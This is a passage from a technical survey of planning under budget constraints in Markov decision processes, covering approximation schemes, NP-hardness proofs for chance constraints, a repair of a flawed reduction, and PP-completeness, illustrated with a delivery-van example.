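With one constraint, the planner can test for feasibility by computing the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. It does this by backward induction, starting at the last step and working towards the first. Let $C_h(s)$ be the lowest cost from state $s$ at step $h$ onwards, with $C_{H+1}(s) = 0$. Then

$$C_h(s) = \min_a \Big\{ c_h(s,a) + f\Big(\big(P_h(s'\mid s,a),\, C_{h+1}(s')\big)_{s'}\Big)\Big\},$$

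where $f$ combines the costs of the possible next states into one number:

| Constraint | What $f$ computes |
|---|---|
| Expectation | $\sum_{s'} P_h(s'\mid s,a)\, C_{h+1}(s')$ |
| Almost-sure | the largest $C_{h+1}(s')$ among the possible next states |
| Anytime | the same maximum, or 0 if that is larger |

The van burns 4 litres to reach the mountain pass. If the pass is open, it burns another 4. If the pass is closed, it takes a detour that burns 14 litres, and takes on 9 litres at the end. From the start of the detour, the almost-sure cost is $14 - 9 = 5$ litres, and the anytime cost is 14 because the van burns all 14 litres before it can refuel. From the start of the trip, the almost-sure cost is $4 + \max(4, 5) = 9$ litres and the anytime cost is $4 + \max(4, 14) = 18$. The pass is closed with probability 0.1, so the expected cost is $4 + 0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 5 = 8.1$ litres.

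A feasible policy exists only if the lowest cost from the starting state is within the budget, and in that case the lowest-cost policy is feasible. McMahan puts the running time at $O(HS^2A)$ for $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions. For a map with 1,000 locations, five roads out of each and 50 steps, that is about 250 million operations, which takes a modern computer seconds. The test fails with two budgets because the route that burns the least fuel may have the highest tolls.

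McMahan calls a cost criterion time-recursive if a policy's cost satisfies an equation of this form, with an $f$ that never decreases when the cost of a next state rises. This lets the planner minimise the cost of each next state separately. The approximation scheme needs a stronger property, which McMahan calls time-space-recursive. It must be possible to compute $f$ by going through the next states one at a time while keeping a single running result:

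$$g(t) = \alpha\Big(\beta\big(P_h(t\mid s,a),\, C_{h+1}(t)\big),\; g(t+1)\Big).$$

Here $t$ runs over the next states, $\beta$ computes the contribution of one of them, and $\alpha$ combines that contribution with the result for the rest. For an expectation constraint, $\beta$ multiplies the probability by the cost and $\alpha$ adds. For the almost-sure and anytime constraints, $\alpha$ takes a maximum. A chance constraint on total cost does not have the recursive property, because the probability of exceeding the budget from a given state depends on how much cost the agent has already accumulated.

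### Swapping the reward and the budget

Backward induction can find the policy that uses the least fuel, but finding the policy with the highest reward within a fuel budget is harder. Under an expectation constraint, how much fuel the van can use if the pass is open depends on how much it would use if the pass were closed, even though no trip involves both. A fuel gauge does not help, because it only records fuel use on the current trip.

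McMahan begins by swapping the objective and the constraint. Instead of maximising reward within a budget, the planner minimises cost while earning at least a required reward. If the required reward is $V^*$, the best that any feasible policy can earn, then any solution to the swapped problem also solves the original. The planner does not know $V^*$ in advance, so it solves the problem for every possible requirement. For the three deliveries, the results are:

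| Pay required (euros) | Least fuel (litres) |
|---|---|
| up to 10 | 5 |
| up to 13 | 6 |
| up to 20 | 10 |
| up to 23 | 11 |
| up to 33 | 16 |

With 10 litres, the van can therefore earn at most 20 euros.

### Value demands

To find the least cost for each requirement when outcomes are random, McMahan adds a value demand $v$ to the state. An agent in state $s$ with demand $v$ has to earn at least $v$ on average from that point on. It picks an action $a$ and also sets a demand $v_{s'}$ for each state that might come next, such that

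$$v \;\le\; r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[v_{s'}\big],$$

where the average runs over the possible next states $s'$, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the van must save at least 10 minutes on average from here, the next road saves 1 minute, and the pass beyond it is open with probability 0.9. The planner could require the van to save 9 more minutes whether or not the pass is open, since $1 + 0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 9 = 10$. It could also require 10 more minutes if the pass is open and none if it is closed, since $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. The planner chooses whichever split costs less.

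The demands separate the two branches. Once the planner has fixed what the van must earn in each case, it can find the cheapest way to meet each demand independently. The least cost satisfies

$$\bar{C}_h(s,v) = \min_{a,\,(v_{s'})}\Big\{ c_h(s,a) + f\Big(\big(P_h(s'\mid s,a),\, \bar{C}_{h+1}(s',v_{s'})\big)_{s'}\Big)\Big\},$$

where the minimum covers only the actions and demands that satisfy the inequality above. After the last step, a demand of zero or less costs nothing, and a positive demand has infinite cost because the agent can no longer earn anything. The best value is then the largest affordable demand at the start:

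$$V^* = \max\{v : \bar{C}_1(s_0,v) \le B\}.$$

The agent starts with the demand $V^*$ and updates it after every step. Its policy is deterministic but depends on the past, only through this number. The van may therefore take different roads from the same town, depending on how it got there.

So far the method is exact but far too slow, because the number of demands the planner might need to consider can be enormous. For ten states, two actions and only three steps, McMahan's bound on this number is $2^{111}$, or more than $10^{33}$.

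### A knapsack problem at every step

Even with a short list of possible demands, choosing how to split a demand is hard. If an action can lead to 20 states and each could receive any of 100 demands, there are $10^{40}$ combinations. McMahan shows that this choice is itself NP-hard, because it includes a version of the knapsack problem in which the goal is to reach a required value at the lowest weight. For an expectation constraint, the planner must choose exactly one item for each next state. The items are the possible demands, and each has a value of $P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{s'}$ and a weight of $P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,\bar{C}_{h+1}(s',v_{s'})$.

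The planner can solve this with a table, as in the ordinary knapsack problem. It goes through the next states in order and keeps track of $u$, the immediate reward plus the value contributed so far. Let $g(t,u)$ be the lowest combined cost of states $t, t+1, \dots, S$ when the running value is $u$. Then

$$g(t,u) = \min_{v_t}\; \alpha\Big(\beta\big(P_h(t\mid s,a),\, \bar{C}_{h+1}(t,v_t)\big),\; g\big(t+1,\; u + P_h(t\mid s,a)\,v_t\big)\Big).$$

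After the last state, the cost is 0 if $u$ meets the demand and infinite otherwise. The planner needs to track only the total value from earlier states, not how it split that value among them. It uses the stronger recursive property here because it must also build up the cost one state at a time.

### Rounding the values

The table is still too large if $u$ and the demands can take any value, so McMahan rounds both down to multiples of

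$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{H(S+1)+1}.$$

Each rounding loses at most $\delta$. Rounding the demands and the running values loses at most $(S+1)\delta$ per step, and so at most $H(S+1)\delta$ over $H$ steps. Rounding the initial demand loses at most another $\delta$, so the total loss is at most $\varepsilon$.

The planner never rounds the costs, so it can check the exact cost of the policy it returns against the budget. Rounding demands down makes them slightly easier to meet, so the lowest cost in the rounded problem is never above the true lowest cost. If a feasible policy exists, the planner finds one whose reward is at least $V^* - \varepsilon$. No feasible policy exists if every entry for the starting state is over budget.

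The running time is $O(H^7S^5A\,r_{\max}^3/\varepsilon^3)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. McMahan reduces this to $O(H^5S^4A\,r_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2)$ by tracking how much of the demand remains instead of how much the planner has covered, so that the same table works for every demand. For the map with 1,000 locations and 50 steps, with rewards of at most 1 and an error of 1, the faster bound is about $10^{21}$ operations before constant factors. The bound assumes that every action can lead to every state. This is not true of a road map, so the actual count would be lower, but the scheme is still much slower than a linear program. McMahan leaves open whether a substantially faster scheme exists.

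For a fixed error $\varepsilon$, the scheme also requires the largest reward to be at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Without this limit, the planner could use the scheme to solve a knapsack problem whose payments are whole numbers with many digits. If two loads had different pay, the difference would be at least 1, so a solution with an error below 1 would be exact.

A second version of the scheme guarantees a reward of at least $(1-\varepsilon)V^*$ and can handle very large rewards, because it rounds to powers of $1/(1-\delta)$ instead of multiples of $\delta$. Its running time depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest rewards. This version requires non-negative rewards. Otherwise, an unavoidable negative reward at the start could bring the best total close to zero, and an allowed error of 1% of that total would be too small to permit much approximation.

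McMahan extends the method to random costs and to discounted problems without a fixed end. In the discounted case, the planner again cuts the problem off at a distant step, and the agent must always have a zero-cost action available so that it can stay within budget after that step. The resulting policies still depend on a value demand, so they are not stationary, and the method does not conflict with the hardness of finding stationary policies.

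### Costs with few digits

For anytime and almost-sure constraints, the planner can also find an exactly optimal policy if the costs are simple enough. McMahan and Zhu do this with state augmentation, building the enlarged set of states forwards from the start. At each step, they include only the combinations of state and running cost that the agent can reach through actions with no immediate risk of exceeding the budget. From some of these combinations, the agent may still have no way to be sure of staying within the budget, and backward induction rules those out.

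The size of this problem depends on its cost diversity $D$, the largest number of different running totals that can occur at any one step. If each delivery uses a whole number of litres of fuel and the tank holds ten litres, $D$ is at most 11. But if the first delivery uses 1 litre and each later one uses twice as much as the one before, every set of deliveries has a different total. After 40 deliveries there are about $10^{12}$ totals if the tank is large enough. The planner can find an optimal policy in $O(HS^2AnD)$ time, where $n$ is the largest number of different costs that a single action can have.

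McMahan and Zhu bound the diversity by the number of binary digits $k$ needed to write each cost. With one constraint,

$$D \le H \cdot 2^{k+1}.$$

For 50 steps and 8-digit costs, there are at most 25,600 totals. For 32-digit costs, the bound is about $4 \times 10^{11}$. The method is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of digits $k$, which means that its running time is polynomial in the problem size once $k$ is fixed. McMahan and Zhu note that real computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, so the method technically runs in polynomial time on any of them, but they acknowledge that it can require a prohibitive amount of computation when $k$ is large.

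### Short horizons and local transitions

Before McMahan's scheme, Majid Khonji and co-authors had found similar schemes for more restricted problems. *Approximability of Constant-Horizon Constrained POMDP* (Khonji, Jasour and Williams, 2019) gave an FPTAS for deterministic policies when the horizon is a fixed constant. The problems it covers are partially observable, so the agent has only incomplete information about the current state. A policy may have to respond differently to every sequence of observations. With ten possible observations per step, there are 1,000 sequences after three steps and $10^{20}$ after twenty.

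Khonji later removed the limit on the horizon for problems in which the agent observes the state, but added a condition called local transitions. Two states at the same step are related if the agent could reach some common future state from both, and the condition requires each state to be related to at most a constant number of others. A process that keeps branching and rarely merges satisfies this, but a road map usually doesn't, because many routes lead to the same town.

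Khonji's scheme also stores the lowest cost for each state and rounded value, and solves a knapsack problem to divide the required value among the next states. It needs local transitions because its policies may depend only on the state and the step. Suppose two towns lead to a third, and the lowest-cost plan requires the van to earn 5 euros from there if it came from one town and 10 if it came from the other. The van may then need to act differently in the third town depending on where it came from, which Khonji's policies do not allow. If the states form a tree, each has only one predecessor and this conflict cannot arise. When a few states can lead to the same later states, the scheme groups them into a cluster and chooses all their actions at once. With five actions per state, a cluster of three states has 125 combinations, but a cluster of twenty has about $10^{14}$.

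McMahan's policies avoid the conflict by keeping the demand in memory, so they need no restriction on the map. The van behaves differently in the third town depending on where it came from. Khonji's scheme produces simpler policies that need no memory, but it works for far fewer problems.

Khonji's scheme applies to average costs and to the probability of entering a risky state. A planner can compute that probability recursively, but not the probability that a total cost exceeds a budget.

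### Experiments

McMahan and Zhu tested their methods on randomly generated knapsack chains with one state and two actions. Accepting an item brought a reward and a cost, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and refusing brought neither. With 15 steps and a budget of 15, the exact method took about a minute. The number of possible running totals can double with each step, so a few more steps would have made the method impractical.

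They also tested an approximate method that rounds the running cost down. It always earns at least the best feasible reward but may exceed the budget by a fraction $\varepsilon$. With 100 steps, a budget of 100 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it took 2 seconds. With $\varepsilon = 1$, which allows the policy to spend up to twice the budget, it took at most 0.0008 seconds. No item costs more than 1, so 100 items always fit within a budget of 100. These runs therefore measure speed but provide little evidence of how well the method chooses when the budget is tight.

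On chains of up to 16 steps, the approximate method earned the same reward as the exact one. With a budget of 10, it took about 0.01 seconds, while the exact method took more than 90 seconds. However, 16 items have an average total cost of only 8, so a budget of 10 would rarely have limited which items could be chosen. McMahan and Zhu also tested a budget of 0.1, which allows very few items, and the approximate method saved little time in that case.

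The budget mattered more in a test with up to 50 steps, where the items cost 25 on average and the budget was 10. The exact method was too slow for this test, so McMahan and Zhu compared the approximate method with a stricter variant, which runs the same algorithm with a budget of $B/(1+\varepsilon)$ so that any overrun stays within the real budget. In principle, the variant's reward can be much lower than the best feasible reward, as with the single delivery that needs the whole tank. The variant's reward is never above the best feasible reward, and the approximate method's is never below it. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two rewards were close even in the worst of ten trials at each horizon, so the variant was nearly optimal on these random chains.

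## One chance constraint on total cost

When a single constraint limits an average or a worst case, a planner can test for feasibility by finding the lowest cost any policy can achieve. This test does not work for a chance constraint, which limits the probability that the total cost goes over budget. Xu and Mannor proved that deciding whether any policy satisfies even one such constraint is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a feasible policy when one exists, even if any reward is acceptable.

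They give the example of someone driving to the airport to catch a plane. Suppose the plane leaves in an hour. One route always takes 55 minutes, and another takes 40 minutes on most days but 90 on one day in five. The second route is faster on average, at 50 minutes, but the driver would miss the plane 20% of the time. Xu and Mannor ask whether some policy earns a total reward $X$ of at least $V$ with probability at least $\alpha$:

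$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}[X \ge V] \ge \alpha.$$

This is a chance constraint written in terms of reward. Setting each cost to the negative of the reward, the budget to $-V$ and $\delta$ to $1-\alpha$ gives the usual condition that the total cost exceeds the budget with probability at most $\delta$.

### From knapsack weights to probabilities

The knapsack problem asks whether some set of items has a total weight of at most $W$ and a total value of at least $V$. Xu and Mannor turn this into a decision process by treating weight as risk. The agent considers the items one at a time. If it skips item $i$, it earns nothing and moves on to the next. If it takes item $i$, it earns $v_i$ and survives with probability $2^{-w_i}$. Otherwise it enters a bad state, where the process ends with a penalty larger than all the values put together, so the agent can't reach the target $V$.

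If the agent tries to take every item in a set $I$, its probability of surviving is

$$\prod_{i \in I} 2^{-w_i} = 2^{-\sum_{i \in I} w_i}.$$

Multiplying the probabilities adds the weights in the exponent. Xu and Mannor set $\alpha = 2^{-W}$, so the agent survives with probability at least $\alpha$ exactly when the total weight is at most $W$.

The three deliveries that pay 13, 10 and 10 euros still have weights of 6, 5 and 5, and the limit is still 10, but a weight now measures the risk of a breakdown instead of litres of fuel. The van completes the first delivery with probability 1/64 and each of the others with probability 1/32.

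| Deliveries accepted | Pay if the van survives | Total weight | Probability of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second or third | 10 | 5 | 1/32 |
| First | 13 | 6 | 1/64 |
| Second and third | 20 | 10 | 1/1,024 |
| First and one other | 23 | 11 | 1/2,048 |
| All three | 33 | 16 | 1/65,536 |

The required probability is $2^{-10}$, or 1/1,024. The van can earn at least 20 euros with this probability by accepting the second and third deliveries. To earn at least 21 euros, it would have to accept the first delivery and one of the others, and would then survive with probability only 1/2,048. The answers are yes for 20 euros and no for 21, as in the knapsack problem.

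For any list of items, if a set of items solves the knapsack problem, a policy that takes exactly those items meets the chance constraint. Conversely, if some policy meets the constraint, the items it takes while it survives must be worth at least $V$ and weigh at most $W$. Remembering the past does not help a policy, because there is only one way to survive up to a given item, so the policy is still a list of items to take. The problem is therefore NP-hard both for policies that use the whole history and for those that use only the current state.

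The reduction also works with nonnegative costs. The planner can count the pay from each refused delivery as a cost, so refusing the three deliveries costs 13, 10 and 10 respectively, accepting one costs nothing, and a breakdown costs 34. Earning at least 20 of the 33 euros then means a total cost of at most 13.

Feasibility is hard here because a chance constraint limits both the total and the probability. Accepting another delivery raises the pay but lowers the chance of surviving, so the planner has to balance the two.

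### Why randomising does not help

The coin-tossing policies that help under an expectation constraint cannot raise the highest achievable probability of reaching a target. Xu and Mannor prove this by imagining that the agent makes all its random choices before it starts. Once it knows the results, it follows a deterministic policy. With a fixed horizon and finitely many states, actions and rewards, there are only finitely many deterministic policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ to choose from. If the agent ends up following $\pi_k$ with probability $\lambda_k$, then

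$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}[X \ge V] = \sum_k \lambda_k\, \mathbb{P}^{\pi_k}[X \ge V] \;\le\; \max_k \mathbb{P}^{\pi_k}[X \ge V],$$

because an average is never higher than the largest number in it.

Suppose the van's target is 20 euros and a coin toss decides which of two loads it carries. Carrying the second and third deliveries succeeds with probability 4/4,096, and carrying the first and second succeeds with probability 2/4,096. This randomised policy therefore succeeds with probability 3/4,096, which is lower than if the van always carried the better load. If any randomised policy is feasible, some deterministic policy is too, so the feasibility problem is equally hard for both kinds. The result also holds for discounted problems without a fixed end, because distant steps add almost nothing to the total.

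### A gap in the proof

A reduction has to run in polynomial time, so it cannot output numbers with exponentially many digits. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) follows the usual convention of writing costs in binary and probabilities as fractions of binary integers. A weight of 1,000,000 then takes 20 binary digits, but the denominator of the matching survival probability, $1/2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, takes more than a million. In general, $w_i$ takes about $\log_2 w_i$ digits but $2^{-w_i}$ takes about $w_i$, so the reduction as printed does not run in polynomial time.

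The reduction is fast if all the weights are small, but a computer can already solve those knapsack problems quickly by filling in a table, so reducing from them does not show that the target problem is hard. This gap also affects later work, because McMahan cites the theorem as the reason that finding even one feasible policy under a chance constraint is NP-hard.

Pferschy, Schauer and Thielen (2019), in *The Product Knapsack Problem*, point out the same mistake in another paper's proof about a knapsack problem in which the value of a load is the product of its items' values. That proof put ordinary knapsack values into the exponent of 2. Pferschy, Schauer and Thielen instead start from the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal products. They turn each number $a$ into a weight by multiplying $\log a$ by a large number $M$ and rounding down.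 $M$ is large enough that rounding cannot make two different products look equal, but small enough to write in polynomially many digits.

Xu and Mannor's theorem is still true. Haase and Kiefer later proved a stronger hardness result by another method, using the usual encoding.

### Repairing the proof

One can also repair the original proof by rounding, although Xu and Mannor do not. The main change is to divide every exponent by $W$, so that the agent survives item $i$ with a probability close to $2^{-w_i/W}$. The agent then survives a load that weighs exactly $W$ with a probability of about 1/2, however large $W$ is.

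The planner first discards every item heavier than $W$, since no solution can include it. For each of the $n$ items that remain, $2^{-w_i/W}$ is at least 1/2. This number usually has infinitely many digits, so the planner replaces it with a fraction $p_i$ whose relative error is at most $1/(8nW)$. An item with zero weight simply gets $p_i = 1$. The required probability becomes

$$\alpha = \frac12\Big(1 - \frac{1}{3W}\Big).$$

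If a load weighs at most $W$, the unrounded probability of surviving it is at least 1/2. Even if every rounding error lowers the product, the result is

$$\prod_{i \in I} p_i \;\ge\; \frac12\Big(1 - \frac{1}{8nW}\Big)^{n} \;\ge\; \frac12\Big(1 - \frac{1}{8W}\Big) \;>\; \alpha.$$

If a load is too heavy, it weighs at least $W+1$, because all the weights are whole numbers. The unrounded probability is then at most $\frac12 \cdot 2^{-1/W}$, which is no more than $\frac12\big(1 - \frac{1}{2W}\big)$. Rounding can raise the product by a factor of at most $\big(1 + \frac{1}{8nW}\big)^n$, which is below $1 + \frac{1}{7W}$. The result is

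$$\prod_{i \in I} p_i \;\le\; \frac12\Big(1 - \frac{1}{2W}\Big)\Big(1 + \frac{1}{7W}\Big) \;<\; \frac12\Big(1 - \frac{5}{14W}\Big) \;<\; \alpha.$$

The last step holds because 5/14 is greater than 1/3. A load therefore meets the required probability exactly when it weighs at most $W$, and the rest of Xu and Mannor's argument applies unchanged.

Each $p_i$ needs only about $\log_2(8nW)$ binary digits, and a computer can calculate that many digits of $2^{-w_i/W}$ in polynomial time. With sixty items and a limit of $10^{30}$, each probability needs 109 binary digits, whereas the original construction could need about $10^{30}$ digits.

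The survival probabilities for the three deliveries are now about 0.660, 0.707 and 0.707, and three decimal places are precise enough. The required probability is 29/60, or about 0.483. The van survives both the second and third deliveries with probability 0.500, which meets the requirement. Its probability of surviving the first delivery and either of the others is 0.467, which is too low.

The gap between the probabilities for a good load and a bad one shrinks in proportion to $1/W$. If the limit $W$ has thirty digits, the two probabilities agree to about thirty decimal places. This version of the problem is therefore hard only for an algorithm that must respect the allowed probability to that precision.

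### Small values of $\delta$

The repaired construction lets the van fail on slightly more than half of its trips, far more than a realistic safety limit would allow, but the problem is just as hard with a limit of 5%. Haase and Kiefer note that a simple construction can change any required probability to 1/2, and a similar one works in the other direction.

Suppose the day begins with a random event. With probability $p$, the van earns $V$ immediately and goes home, and otherwise it faces the deliveries as before. Its overall probability of failure is $1-p$ times the probability of failing once it faces the deliveries. To turn a limit of $1-\alpha$ into a limit of 5%, the planner sets

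$$1-p = \frac{0.05}{1-\alpha}.$$

For the three deliveries, $1-\alpha$ is 31/60, so the deliveries come up on about 9.7% of days. The van stays within the 5% limit overall only if its policy on those days solves the original problem.

The same method works for any smaller positive $\delta$. For a larger $\delta$, the random event can make the van fail immediately instead. Finding a feasible policy is therefore NP-hard for every fixed $\delta$ strictly between 0 and 1. If $\delta$ is 0, the constraint must hold almost surely, and backward induction finds a feasible policy quickly.

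### Finding the best policy when feasibility is easy

If nothing in the problem is random, finding a feasible policy is easy again, but finding the best one is still hard. Suppose the three deliveries always use 6, 5 and 5 litres, and the van may exceed its ten-litre budget on at most a fraction $\delta$ of trips. Sending the van out empty is feasible. A deterministic policy exceeds the budget either always or never, so finding the best one is again the knapsack problem, with an optimal value of 20 euros.

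A randomised policy can do better by deliberately going over budget on a fraction $\delta$ of trips. The constraint does not depend on how much the van overspends, so on those trips it may as well accept every delivery. If $K$ is the highest pay that fits within the budget, the best value is

$$V^* = (1-\delta)\,K + \delta \sum_i v_i.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, this is $0.95 \times 20 + 0.05 \times 33 = 20.65$ euros. No policy can earn more, because the van earns at most $K$ on a trip within budget and at most the sum of all payments on any other trip.

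Since $K = (V^* - \delta \sum_i v_i)/(1-\delta)$, anyone who could compute $V^*$ quickly could also compute $K$ quickly. Computing the best value is therefore NP-hard for randomised policies too. Xu and Mannor also note that the best policy under a chance constraint may have to randomise, even though feasibility never requires it. In this example, one random choice is enough. The van accepts the first delivery with probability 0.05 and always accepts the other two.

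Approximation is still possible here. A planner can use the FPTAS for knapsack to find a load worth nearly $K$, then carry that load on the trips that stay within budget. The resulting policy is feasible and nearly optimal. In the construction with breakdowns, finding any feasible policy is hard, which rules out this kind of approximation.

In September 2026, Lu and Yi published a similar proof for discounted problems, showing that finding the best deterministic policy under a discounted chance constraint is NP-hard even when the planner knows the transitions and nothing is random. Their process has one state for each knapsack item. Discounting multiplies the reward and cost at step $j$ by $\gamma^{j-1}$, so they cancel this factor by dividing the value and weight of item $j$ by it in advance. They also divide all the rewards and costs by constants to keep each between 0 and 1. The total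 discounted reward and cost are then proportional to the total value and weight of the chosen items. As in the example above, a deterministic policy violates the constraint with probability 0 or 1, so the proof works for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1.

This proof also uses powers, but the exponent is the item's position in the list instead of its weight. With sixty items and a discount factor of 0.9, the largest power needed is $0.9^{59}$, whose numerator and denominator each have fewer than 200 binary digits. The reduction therefore runs in polynomial time for any fixed rational discount factor. Skipping every item is always feasible, so the result rules out computing the best policy exactly but not approximating it.

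Most of Lu and Yi's paper is about learning when the agent does not know the transition probabilities. They find that the number of samples needed to earn a nearly optimal reward depends on the desired accuracy in the same way as without constraints. Certifying that a policy is safe takes additional samples. This result assumes that the agent has a planner that can solve the chance-constrained problem, and Lu and Yi do not claim that such a planner would run in polynomial time.

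### Why backward induction fails

Backward induction picks one best action for each state and step, regardless of what happened earlier, but under a chance constraint the safest action can depend on how much of the budget the agent has already used. In an example adapted from Xu and Mannor, the van has a fuel budget of 10 litres and burns either 4 or 6 litres on the first leg, with equal probability. It then chooses between a steady road, on which it always burns 5 litres, and an uncertain road, on which it burns 4 or 7 with equal probability.

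| Burnt on the first leg | Total by the steady road | Total by the uncertain road |
|---|---|---|
| 4 litres | 9, always within budget | 8 or 11, within budget half the time |
| 6 litres | 11, never within budget | 10 or 13, within budget half the time |

If the van always takes the same road, it stays within budget on half of its trips, whichever road that is. If it takes the steady road after a 4-litre leg and the uncertain road after a 6-litre leg, it stays within budget on 75% of trips. The safer road at the junction depends on how much fuel the van has already used, so the planner must keep track of that amount.

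The problem does not arise when the planner minimises an average or a worst case. The van burns 5 litres on the steady road, compared with 5.5 on average and 7 at worst on the uncertain one, so the steady road is better by both measures, however much fuel the van has already burnt.

The planner also has to consider the branches of a trip together, as it does under an expectation constraint. Suppose the mountain pass is open on half of all trips, and the van may exceed its budget on at most 5% of trips. If it overspends on 8% of the trips when the pass is closed, it may overspend on at most 2% of the trips when the pass is open.

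### Adding the accumulated cost to the state

Xu and Mannor deal with past costs by state augmentation. They start with whole-number rewards, and their method also works for whole-number costs. Let $F_h(s,b)$ be the highest probability of finishing within budget from state $s$ at step $h$, when $b$ litres of the budget remain. Then

$$F_h(s,b) = \max_a \sum_{s',\,c} P_h(s',c \mid s,a)\; F_{h+1}(s',\,b-c),$$

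where $P_h(s',c \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$ and costs $c$. After the last step, $F_{H+1}(s,b)$ is 1 if $b$ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. A feasible policy exists exactly when $F_1(s_0,B)$ is at least $1-\delta$.

If the first leg burnt 4 litres, the van has 6 left at the junction, and its highest probability of staying within budget is 1. If the first leg burnt 6, the van has 4 left and the probability is 0.5. The value at the start is the average of the two, 0.75. A policy can therefore satisfy the chance constraint if and only if $\delta$ is at least 0.25.

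For a process with $T$ steps and rewards of at most $K_{\max}$ in absolute value, the running total lies between $-TK_{\max}$ and $TK_{\max}$. The enlarged problem has roughly $2TK_{\max}$ copies of each original state, so the algorithm is pseudo-polynomial.

Haase and Kiefer note that when costs are never negative, the planner does not need to track totals above the budget. All of those totals have the same result, so one extra entry can stand for them. For a map with 1,000 locations and a ten-litre budget in whole litres, each location needs 11 entries for the totals from 0 to 10 and one for everything above, which makes 12,000 augmented states at each step.

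The running time grows only polynomially with the number of digits in the probabilities, so many-digit probabilities alone don't make the problem hard. In the breakdown example, if the payments are small whole numbers, the planner can find the safest policy quickly even when the survival probabilities have many digits.

Xu and Mannor find the policy with the highest reward by turning the chance constraint into an expectation constraint. They add the running total to the state, so the final state shows whether the agent has gone over budget. The planner can then charge a cost of 1 for overspending and limit the expected charge, using the linear program for expected costs with one variable for each combination of step, state, total and action. The program optimises all branches together, so it can divide the allowed probability of overspending among them. At least one optimal policy depends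 only on the step, the state and the running total, although it may have to randomise.

If the rewards are not whole numbers, Xu and Mannor round them down to multiples of $\varepsilon/T$, so that the total error over $T$ steps is at most $\varepsilon$. The running time is then polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ as well as in $K_{\max}$ and the size of the problem. The algorithm finds a policy $\hat\pi$ such that, for every other policy $\pi$,

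$$\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}[X \ge V] \;\ge\; \mathbb{P}^{\pi}[X \ge V + \varepsilon].$$

For the van, with $\varepsilon$ equal to 0.01 litres, the policy stays within 10 litres at least as often as any policy can stay within 9.99. This guarantee may not be enough to decide whether a feasible policy exists. If the constraint requires the van to stay within budget on 95% of trips and the algorithm finds a policy that does so on 94%, some other policy might still reach 95% by burning between 9.99 and 10 litres on some trips.

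Xu and Mannor tested the exact algorithm on a machine that wears out over 20 steps. At each step, the owner can do nothing, which is free but leaves the machine in a worse state, or replace it at a random cost. They computed one policy with the lowest average cost and five others that each maximised the probability of staying within a different spending limit (5, 6, 7, 8 or 9). They then simulated each policy 1,000 times. For each limit, the policy computed for that limit had the best chance of staying within it.

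### Chance constraints on a single decision

Researchers studied chance constraints on one-off decisions long before they applied them to Markov decision processes. For example, an electricity company might have to decide how much power to generate before it knows how strongly the wind will blow, and want to meet demand with a probability of at least 95%. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (Geng and Xie, 2019) traces the first chance-constrained program to 1958. *Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) notes that these problems are also NP-hard, even with linear constraints and finitely many scenarios.

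Part of the difficulty is choosing the scenarios in which to let the constraint fail. With 100 equally likely scenarios and a 5% limit on the probability of failure, there are more than 75 million ways to choose five scenarios. With 1,000 scenarios, there are about $10^{85}$ ways to choose fifty.

Geng and Xie report that the general problem is strongly NP-hard, which means it remains hard even when all the numbers are small. It therefore has no pseudo-polynomial algorithm like Xu and Mannor's unless P = NP. Xu and Mannor's algorithm only has to track one running total, whereas in a single-period program each scenario can impose a different constraint on the same decision. Geng and Xie also report that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution within a constant factor of the best unless P = NP.

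A common workaround is to impose a stricter constraint that is easier to handle. Jiang and Chen study one that limits the conditional value at risk, which for a 5% limit is roughly the average cost in the worst 5% of cases. Any decision that meets the stricter constraint also meets the original chance constraint, but it may be much more cautious than necessary. The van that accepts all three deliveries on 5% of trips burns 16 litres on each of those trips, so with a ten-litre budget it satisfies the chance constraint but fails the stricter one. The stricter constraint may also have no solution when the original does, so this approach cannot guarantee a feasible decision either.

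## Calculating the probability of overspending exactly

In Xu and Mannor's problem with breakdowns, the hard part is choosing the load. Once the planner has chosen it, the probability of surviving it is a product of a few known numbers. But when costs are random, calculating the probability of overspending can be hard even for a fixed policy.

Suppose the van has three regular customers, and serving them uses 6, 5 and 5 litres. Each customer calls with probability 1/2 each day, independently of the others, and the van serves everyone who calls. The eight combinations of calls are equally likely and use 0, 5, 5, 6, 10, 11, 11 and 16 litres. Three of these totals exceed the van's ten-litre budget, so it overspends with probability 3/8.

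The average fuel use is half the sum of the customers' fuel needs, so it is easy to calculate for any number of customers. To calculate the probability of overspending, the planner can fill in a table with the probability of each running total, but like the knapsack table, it becomes too large if the fuel needs have many digits.

### Counting subsets

Haase and Kiefer proved that, for acyclic processes with costs written in binary, deciding whether a fixed policy stays within budget with at least a given probability is PP-complete. This means the problem is in the class PP and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. In an acyclic process, no state can occur twice. Any problem with a fixed horizon takes this form if the planner makes a separate copy of each state for each step.

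PP (probabilistic polynomial time) is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some randomised polynomial-time algorithm outputs yes with probability at least 1/2 when the right answer is yes, and with probability below 1/2 when it is no. These two probabilities may be extremely close together, so running the algorithm many times may not reveal the right answer. The budget problem is in PP because an algorithm can simulate one trip and output yes if the trip stays within budget. If the required probability is not 1/2, a random event at the start can shift it to 1/2, as in the previous section.

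The proof of hardness relies on counting. For the three customers, five of the eight combinations burn at most 10 litres and four burn at most 9. The difference is one, so exactly one group of customers burns exactly 10 litres, namely the two who need 5 each. For $n$ customers and a target of $T$ litres,

$$\#\{\text{groups that burn exactly } T\} = 2^n\big(\mathbb{P}[\text{total} \le T] - \mathbb{P}[\text{total} \le T-1]\big).$$

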